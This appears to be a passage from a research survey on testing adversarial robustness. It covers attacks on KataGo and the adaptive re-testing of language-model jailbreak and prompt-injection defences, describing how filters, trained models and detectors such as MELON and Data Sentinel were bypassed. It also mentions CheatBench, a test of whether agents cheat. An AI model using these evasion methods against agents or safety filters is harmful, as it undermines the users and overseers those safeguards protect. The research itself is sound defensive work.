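Wu's constructed positions worked well against attacks he already knew. In February 2024 he added positions from the two attacks on the December network. By May, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then took an older adversary and trained it against the May network for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computing used to train that network. The adversary won 75% of games with a larger, oblong ring.

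*Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary, describes the gift attack, which works without a ring. KataGo needlessly offers two stones, and the adversary captures them. KataGo then tries to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, so a group that the adversary had lost comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

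For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The final network lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained without any of the intermediate networks, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. That adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder. However, the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

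All nine adversaries used some version of the ring. People find the versions similar and about equally easy to defend against, but learning to counter one did not reliably help the network counter the next.

This defence also seems to have made the network weaker at ordinary Go. The original KataGo network, which was trained without it, beat the defended network in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues switched off several of KataGo's usual training features for simplicity, so the defence may not account for all of the lost strength.

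The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. A version of the adversary trained against it won 78% of games, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

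The ring attack also beat a transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues, so the attack does not depend on convolutional networks. They think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, since a program that meets only opponents with its own habits may never play games that expose its misjudgment of rings. But the transformer is weaker evidence about superhuman programs, because it played only at about the level of top professionals and had far less training than its attacker.

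The researchers think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program fully. The obstacle was that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which helped simulated robots in work by Vinitsky and colleagues.

### Where the problem stands

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, and nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on those. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes for KataGo's May 2026 release, lists experimental support for training transformers but no fix for ring attacks. That is weak evidence either way, because Wu's earlier fixes were changes to the training games, which need not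 appear in release notes. The current networks may well resist every published attack, as the May 2024 network nearly did before Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against it.

### If the positions almost never arise

Good evidence suggests that rings hardly ever occur in normal games, so one could argue that the weakness barely affects KataGo's strength. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before they did. KataGo also remains very strong against people who play normally. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The head start was worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported after the second game. Shin needed two extra stones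 to win by ordinary play, while Pelrine had used the ring to beat an earlier version after giving it nine stones.

But how often a ring appears depends on the opponent. Let q be the share of games with a ring, w KataGo's win rate in games without one, and c its win rate in games with one. Its overall win rate is then

W = (1 − q) · w + q · c.

Suppose a Go program wins 99% of games without a ring of stones and 3% of games with one, and a ring appears in one normal game in 10,000. The weakness then lowers the program's overall win rate by about 0.01 percentage points, far too little for a tester to notice. An opponent who can force a ring in every game lowers the win rate to 3%. Self-play and games against ordinary players measure the win rate only when rings are very rare.

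Average strength is enough when nobody gains by fooling the program. A player can mostly rely on KataGo to review a finished game, because neither side was trying to confuse it. The same is true of research such as *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), which uses KataGo's estimates of who will own each part of the board to measure the tension in a game. Its measurements stayed stable when the amount of search changed. That check used only KataGo's self-play games, so it could not reveal weaknesses that do not appear in self-play, but such weaknesses would matter little in the study of normal games.

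Testing a Go program only against opponents its makers chose is not enough when a real opponent gains by winning and can practise, as in a prize match or against a bot on a ranked server. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, has agents play KataGo from favourable positions and counts a win only if KataGo resigns. An agent that found a blind spot could win without being good at Go. The limit of eight moves per game leaves little room to build the ring of stones known to beat KataGo, though it might not rule out a shorter trick.

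Wang and colleagues worry about similar failures in automated trading and self-driving cars, though their results don't show that those systems have such weaknesses. But a trading program faces competitors who profit from its mistakes, and good results against ordinary competitors would not show how it would do against one who had practised on a copy of it.

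## Twelve language model defences, tested again by outsiders

Anyone can practise against a copy of most published language model defences, as they can with KataGo. Designers still tend to test these defences on collections of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or with a general-purpose attack algorithm given little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve of them with adaptive attacks. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

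Two of the researchers who retested the defences, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had earlier broken many of the image defences described in Section 2. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. They think language model defences are tested less well now than image defences were a decade ago.

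### Two earlier warnings

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 paper by Li, Han and colleagues, compared experienced human attackers with six automated attacks. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming. The automated attacks sent a single message, while the people could hold a conversation. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and each person had 30 minutes per request. Another person and a language model then checked the successes.

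People succeeded on 51.7% of the requests against Circuit Breakers, later one of the twelve re-tested defences, while the six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3%. The designers of Cygnet, a closed commercial system, had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Cygnet therefore looked safer than Circuit Breakers under automated attacks but less safe under human ones. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing people with programs because the set-ups differed in several ways. Their experiment can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of human ingenuity.

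Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, attacked eight defences for agents, language models that can use tools such as email. They added a string of text to each injected instruction and let an algorithm called GCG improve it piece by piece. GCG uses the gradient to find replacements that make the agent more likely to call the attacker's chosen tool. If a detector guards the agent, the string must also get past the detector, so the algorithm minimises

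α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect.

L_attack is low when the agent is likely to obey, L_detect is low when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless, and α sets the balance between them.

One detector caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones against one agent and 10% against another. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. Zhan and colleagues also measured how much of this success came from adapting to the defence. A perplexity filter flags text that reads like gibberish, as GCG's strings usually do. With the filter on, strings optimised against an undefended agent succeeded 24% of the time, while strings that were also optimised to read naturally succeeded 76% of the time.

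These attackers had full access to the inner workings of two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Zhan and colleagues did not test defences in combination. The later re-test used larger models, and most of its attacks needed less access.

### Four kinds of defence

Nasr and colleagues chose defences that work in different ways:

- Prompting defences change the text around the model's task. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. RPO uses a gradient search to find a standing instruction that blocks jailbreaks.
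- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that screen what the model reads or writes.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a secret check that they assume the attacker doesn't know about.

The training examples can be very uniform. To build MetaSecAlign from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025, *Meta SecAlign*) took ordinary instructions paired with data, inserted a second instruction into the data, and trained the model to prefer the answer to the first instruction. In 90% of the examples, the second instruction appeared without disguise at the beginning or end of the data. In the other 10%, it followed a fake turn of conversation.

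Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. To evade this defence, an attacker must change the main model's task while letting the detector still repeat the key.

### Four ways of searching for an attack

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well they work, keeps the best, and uses them to propose new ones.

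The gradient attack was GCG, which requires full access to the model. Nasr and colleagues used it only on RPO. They find gradient attacks unreliable on language models because small changes in wording have large and unpredictable effects.

In the reinforcement learning attack, a second language model writes the candidates. It gets five tries per session and 32 sessions for each case. After each try, it receives the target's answer and a score. Training then makes it more likely to write candidates like those that scored well. The scores use the probabilities the target assigns to particular words, so the attacker needs access to those probabilities as well as the finished answers, but not to the gradient.

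The search attack keeps a pool of candidates and uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite the promising ones. A critic model reads the target's responses and rates each candidate from 1 to 10. The attack can make up to 800 queries per case. When the target has a filter, the attacker also sees the filter's verdict and confidence score, which an ordinary outsider might not see.

The human attackers entered a contest and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them which defence, if any, was running.

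### What the re-test found

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on the tasks its designers had used and added some others. Many of the results come from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles work such as email, calendars and chat messages while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. They used 80 AgentDojo cases for the search attack.

| Defence | Tested on | Static or earlier result | Adaptive attack |
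|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | AgentDojo, with MetaSecAlign | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo, with MetaSecAlign | 4% | 99% |
| RPO | HarmBench | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | 8.3% | 100% |
| StruQ | Forcing a fixed phrase | near 0% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% |
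| PIGuard | AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Swapping one task for another | near 0% | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | AgentDojo, with Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The figures in the third column come from different sources. The designers reported those for StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel, and the one for Circuit Breakers comes from the 2024 study. The rest come from the re-testers' own runs of AgentDojo's standard attack.

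Spotlighting's 1% is mostly due to the model it was tested on. The standard attacks succeeded only 5% of the time on MetaSecAlign without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded 30% of the time with no defence and 28% with Spotlighting. A tester who chose Gemini would have seen that Spotlighting did very little, even without an adaptive attack.

The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so every defence would have scored perfectly on a static test. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model.

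Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the results for three of their four models, where the search succeeded at least 95% of the time with either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. On GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be chance, since results vary a lot between runs of the search, and Nasr and colleagues expect more runs to break GPT-5 Mini too. But their figures don't show that Spotlighting was useless there.

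PIGuard stopped more attacks than the other filters, but it also kept models from completing many ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. Blocking more of everything can't fully explain why PIGuard stopped more attacks, because Protect AI reduced task completion at least as much on all four models and stopped fewer attacks.

Many successful injections presented the attacker's action as a routine step that the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Such text doesn't look harmful by itself, so a filter that caught it would also reject many normal office messages. Attackers usually got past StruQ and the other trained models by imitating the official instructions that the models had learned to obey. The re-testers compare the models' training with training an image classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures, which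 also fails against new attacks.

### What knowledge of a defence is worth

MELON lets us measure this fairly directly. It runs the agent twice. In the first run, which is normal, it records every tool the agent uses. In the second, it removes the user's request and asks only for a summary of the material the agent has read. Suppose the user asked for a list of people invited to a meeting, and the agent emailed a stranger in both runs. The user's request can't have caused the second email, so the instruction must have been in the material, and MELON raises an alarm.

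The search attack reached a 76% success rate on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about MELON. By trial and error, it found injections that happened to work only in the first run. The re-testers then gave the attacking model MELON's paper and code. It soon learned to make the injected instruction conditional, so that an agent asked to write a summary would ignore it, and the success rate rose to 95%.

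So keeping MELON's design secret helped somewhat, but not enough to rely on, because an attacker who knew nothing about the design still succeeded about three times in four. The design is also hard to keep secret once a paper describes it, and under the rule from Section 1 a tester should assume that the attacker has read that paper.

Knowing how a defence works can help a weaker attacker more than this. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, describes using AI coding assistants such as Claude Code to read a defence's code and write attacks against it. The assistants found hidden prompts and assumptions in Data Sentinel, MELON and a newer defence called DRIFT, and raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

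### A contest with over 500 entrants

The human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge gave them a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, and they wrote the text that the agent would come across while working. Shorter attacks earned more points. Every challenge was beaten by at least one entrant.

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the automated search on 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of these, while the search succeeded on 69%.

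The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest shows that a large crowd is a better test than one automated run, but it is weak evidence that a typical expert is better than the search.

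The share of submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard on. PromptGuard presumably didn't make attacks easier, but the prizes encouraged people to resubmit a working attack in ever shorter versions, so one discovery could count as many successes. Counting the scenarios that at least one attacker broke avoids this problem.

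### One round or fifteen

People improve their attacks by learning from what fails, and Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much a language model gains by doing the same. They built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model tries to make a defending model break a rule, for example by revealing a password or accepting a forged review score. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, while the defender starts each round afresh, like a chatbot in a new conversation.

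| Defending model | Success by round 1 | Success by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In the abstract on the website of the conference, ICML 2026, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

Fifteen attempts would succeed more often than one even if the attacker learned nothing. Attackers succeeded in the first round in about 0.3% of all 945 contests. Fifteen independent attempts with that chance would succeed about 5% of the time, but the actual figure was 11.4%. A separate experiment on three scenarios shows the effect of learning more clearly. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the answers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while those who also had 15 attempts but no memory of them succeeded in none.

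Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful series of attacks. The attacks worked again 67.2% of the time on the model they had beaten, but only 11.8% of the time on the other two. A tester who reuses successful attacks from one model on another will therefore miss most of what an attacker could achieve by starting again on the second model.

The size of the gap between round 1 and round 15 depends partly on how Jain and colleagues chose their scenarios. They revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, and the gap would have been smaller if attacks had succeeded immediately. Success also depends on whether the defender has memory of earlier rounds. In one experiment, adding that memory cut the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. An attacker can usually get around the memory by starting a new conversation.

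### What the guard was allowed to read

A better attack doesn't reveal every kind of exaggeration. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied one that comes from the test program itself. When an operator puts a filter in front of a model, some refusals come from the filter and some from the model. Designers normally report the total and credit it to the filter. The two are easy to count separately, because the filter always answers with the same fixed sentence. The filter's share is

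share = filter's refusals / (filter's refusals + model's refusals).

Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard, a text filter, with 100 harmful requests at a time.

| What WildGuard read | Filter's refusals | Model's refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
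| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The cases in the first two rows can happen in real use. A text filter can't read pictures, so an attacker can bypass it by putting the undisguised request in one. The total may hide this failure. On one model, 91 of 100 responses to requests in pictures were refusals, but none came from WildGuard or a similar text filter. On another model, which usually answered such requests, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no filter and about as often with a text filter. A filter that could read pictures reduced the success rate to 2%.

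The case in the last row can't happen in real use, because no attacker supplies a plain copy of a disguised request. It happens in tests when the program stores the original request beside the disguised version and passes the filter the wrong one. The filter then appears to catch disguised requests. A stronger attack wouldn't expose the mistake, because the filter would still receive the plain request.

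When Zhang and colleagues gave a different defence, ECSO, only what the attacker had sent, its largest measured reduction in attack success fell from 63 points to 3. They looked for the same mistake in the published code of several other projects and found code that made the mistake easy to make, but no other published result that it had inflated. Other testers should check for it, although there is little evidence so far that it is common.

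Missing information also affects defences for agents that use websites. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built pop-ups that look like ordinary sign-in requests or security checks. The button leads somewhere harmful, but the address appears only in the page's code, not in a screenshot. The attackers knew how each defence worked, though not its internal settings, and had up to ten rounds to improve the pop-up's text and appearance. They succeeded about 92% of the time on average, across 10 defence set-ups for agents given only screenshots and 11 for agents also given a list of the page's buttons and links. The high figure partly reflects the choice of attack, since a defence given only the screenshot can't check where the button leads.

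### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested one defence at a time, whereas a company would probably use several. However, they combined most of the AgentDojo defences with MetaSecAlign. PIGuard with MetaSecAlign still failed 64% of the time, and MELON with MetaSecAlign failed 84% of the time. These results are evidence against simply stacking these defences, but they don't cover a service that also limits what the agent can do, watches for repeated attempts and bans suspicious accounts.

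The attackers also had large budgets. Nasr and colleagues defend this by comparing their work with cryptography, where a defence counts as broken if a cluster of computers can defeat it in a day. Most of the search attacks needed much less. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries. Spotlighting raised that to 14 and PIGuard to 46. The hardest case was MELON with GPT-5 Mini, where the median was 110. These medians leave out failed searches, so they make the attacks look somewhat easier than they were. Even so, a limit of a few hundred queries would have stopped few of the successful searches.

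The table of results can't be used to rank the defences, because the rows use different tasks, models and attacks, and Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work in each case. For example, PIGuard's 71% and StruQ's 100% don't show that PIGuard is safer. The twelve defences also aren't a random sample, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail. A few of the successes could have been grading errors, which are discussed in the next section, though Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand.

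### How designers have responded

Some of the re-testers were insiders who helped break their own work. Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search attack, helped design StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff, who helped organise the contest, wrote the guide to Prompt Sandwiching that the re-test cites. These two had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

When MetaSecAlign's designers revised their paper after the re-test, they still described their training method as improving security against both static and adaptive attacks. Their own adaptive attack, which they call basic, succeeded 0.5% of the time on one set of tasks and 6.4% on another. The search attack's 96% was on a third set, so the figures don't contradict each other. But a designer who runs only a basic adaptive attack is in the same position as the image researchers in Section 2, who reused an old attack and stopped when it failed. One of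 MetaSecAlign's designers is David Wagner, who had helped break many of those image defences.

PIGuard's designers have been more critical of their own filter. Three of them helped write *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark whose tasks include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. PIGuard couldn't distinguish these from attacks, and an agent with PIGuard completed almost none of the tasks. The benchmark uses a standard static attack, so it provides little evidence about PIGuard's security. But the results show that a designer's choice of test can hide how much a defence interferes with legitimate tasks, as well as the defence's weaknesses.

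### Restricting what an agent can do

The outside testers left out one group of defences, those that work without recognising attacks. The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025. Its design assumes that some prompt injections will succeed and limits what a compromised model can do.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of a meeting to the address in Bob's latest email. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system built on CaMeL, describes the design, it would work roughly like this:

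1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the email, find the address, fetch the minutes, send them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and uses the tools.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the address. It can't use tools or give instructions to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
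5. Before each use of a tool, a fixed policy checks the labels and allows or denies the action.

An instruction in the email to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files. An attacker could still trick the second model into returning a different address. The policy can then block the minutes from being sent, because the new recipient isn't allowed to read them.

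*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as much text as an ordinary agent. Its designers found two ways to leak information from it indirectly. In one, the attacker causes an error and learns something private from whether the program stops. CaMeL does not prevent injections that only change what the agent tells the user, for example by making a summary misleading.

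Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL because their attack would certainly fail in most of their scenarios, where the agent makes its plan before it reads anything the attacker wrote. That is a good technical reason, though five of the team's fourteen members had also helped design CaMeL. The team suggests testing such defences on tasks where the right plan depends on what the agent reads.

Li and colleagues count only 6 tasks among AgentDojo's 97 that require the agent to change its plan, so a defence that fixes the plan in advance loses little there. Every task in AgentDyn requires such a change. *DRIFT* (2025), which introduces a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of them. An agent that can't do the work is also hard to hijack, so results on AgentDyn don't yet show how well CaMeL would resist an adaptive attacker on such tasks.

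Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security firm that builds such defences, ran a small adaptive test on Progent, a related system that checks each tool use against rules but lets a language model update the rules as the agent works. The team wrote injections meant to persuade that model to permit the attacker's action. Progent had cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the new attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The team suspects that the injections' politer wording also made the agent less likely to obey them. The test covered one type of attack on one small model. The agent completed 27% of its tasks with Progent, down from 45% without it.

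Zhang, Guan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that gives some further support for fixed rules. An adaptive attacker faced nine set-ups and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but did not break output filtering by fixed rules. Rules are harder to attack than a model's judgment because persuasive wording has no effect on them. But designers also chose most of the tests that support fixed rules, and Narisetty and colleagues name an attack they have not yet tried, which reaches the attacker's goal using only actions the rules allow.

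## When attackers' own tests overstate weakness

Outsiders choose their tests too, and a paper about a new jailbreak is easier to publish if the jailbreak nearly always works. The reported success rate can be too high because the grader accepts useless answers, or because the attacker tried a hundred times and counted only the best result.

### Empty answers counted as successes

Early jailbreak researchers often counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. One team reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and showed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack and read the full answers. Most were empty or incoherent, and none contained usable information about explosives.

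They built a new grader, StrongREJECT, in which a language model follows written scoring instructions. It decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for being convincing gets (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.375. A search for refusal phrases would count the same answer as a complete success.

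To check the grader, five people rated 1,361 answers that four models had given under 17 jailbreaks. The table shows the average distance between some of the graders' scores and the median human rating, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Grader | Average error |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| Language model asked only whether the answer was a refusal | +0.35 |
| GPT-4 with a scale of harmfulness | +0.21 |
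| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 |
| Classifier trained for HarmBench | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 |

Searching for refusal phrases even got the order of the jailbreaks wrong. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so people tended to give lower ratings to the attacks it rated higher.

Souly and colleagues then tested 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests. Only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o, and most scored well below what their inventors had reported. The size of the drop is hard to state because an average of 0.3 could mean that 30% of answers were excellent or that all of them were poor. But an attacker who used the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged 0.95. Grading errors inflate that figure somewhat, because it takes the highest of 37 scores for each request. Still, the result suggests that researchers had overrated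 most of the individual attacks but were not far wrong about how easily the model could be broken.

Some of the "forbidden" requests used to test jailbreaks were harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at a large study whose 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the study's ten requests about political activity. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests "succeeded" without any jailbreak.

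### The jailbreak tax

A convincing answer can be wrong, and it takes an expert to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They told Llama 3.1 models not to answer questions about maths or biology, or trained them to refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drugs, which the model usually refused without further training. They also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and potions, and kept only those the model could solve in that version, so that odd wording alone would not explain any mistakes.

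They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

Refusals don't count towards the jailbroken accuracy, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers the attacker gets. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request, it lost 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% of the answers correct. Across all the experiments, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. For instance, filling the prompt with examples of the model answering such questions reduced accuracy very little. The tax was not clearly related to how often an attack got an answer. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a similar attack got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy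 fell by up to 26%.

PAIR was one of the most effective attacks in the StrongREJECT tests, yet it reduced accuracy on maths more than any other attack. PAIR rewords the prompt, which can easily spoil a maths problem but may do less damage to a general request for instructions. StrongREJECT also rates how convincing an answer is, and a wrong answer can still be convincing.

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less on newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on the company's models, using five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Many of the jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and the stronger models were better at decoding it. Nikolić and colleagues had not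 found that larger models lost less accuracy, but they compared three sizes of one older model.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current safety filters, so these figures describe what an attacker would get after evading the filters by some other means. The questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that a jailbroken model gives poor answers.

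### Graders that err in both directions

Researchers still disagree about how reliable automated graders are. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels on two sets of answers. StrongREJECT's method matched the human labels on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other. JailbreakBench's grader had a precision of only 64.7% on the second set, so more than a third of the successes it counted were false. JADES did best on both sets, but one of them comes from the same paper as JADES, which may have helped it there.

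*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for graders. It used human labels for 6,642 answers to harmful requests, and four widely used graders did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. But StrongREJECT's trained version had already flagged all of these answers as harmful, so the sample left out the easy cases. The result is therefore weak evidence of a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers, but it is more relevant to attacks that make thousands of attempts and keep whatever the grader flags. In one comparison, an attack of this kind that randomly changes spelling and capitalization had the highest success rate before correction for false successes and the lowest afterwards.

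Graders also miss real successes, which makes a model look safer than it is. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares graders on 596 answers with human labels. For every 100 harmful answers, a trained classifier would flag 97, along with about 19 harmless ones, while the weakest of three general chat models would flag only 6. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer changed the chat models' verdict in 39% to 88% of cases. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), small graders put the success rate on one set of answers at 1.0%, while the comparison figure was 24.8%. These graders agreed with leading models 66.7% to 83.2% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a grader that never flags anything would be right 75% of the time if a quarter of the answers were harmful.

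Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the combined effect of both errors. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

measured rate = (share of real successes caught) × a + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − a).

In their example, attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the grader correctly judges 80% of the answers from each. But the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

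### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. An attacker could truthfully report either figure, since 2% of attempts succeed and 87% of requests get a harmful answer within 100 attempts. But comparing one kind of figure with the other is misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from choosing the best of 392 answers to each request, and the 31% from a single answer.

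They also sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests in their original wording, 50 times each, with the randomness setting high. By their grader's count, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88% with about as many attempts, though with a different grader. Much of the apparent power of elaborate jailbreaks may therefore come from the number of tries, but that would not mean the model is more robust.

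Repetition also multiplies grading errors. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. The inflation can be much smaller. In Nguyen and colleagues' repeated-request experiment (Section 1), an informal check by hand found successes on about 42% of requests, compared with the grader's 50%.

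The 87% is also based on the assumption that every request is equally likely to succeed. The table shows three cases, each with a 2% success rate on the first attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | Requests that succeed within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 87% |
| 4% for half of the requests, none for the rest | 49% |
| 2 requests in 100 always succeed, the rest never | 2% |

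Real requests do differ in this way. According to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on the attack, the model and the grader. With α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts would reduce the number of unbroken requests to about 40% of what it was. The researchers made 100 attempts per request and used this rule to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request separately gave an error of 12.0 points, because the formula assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

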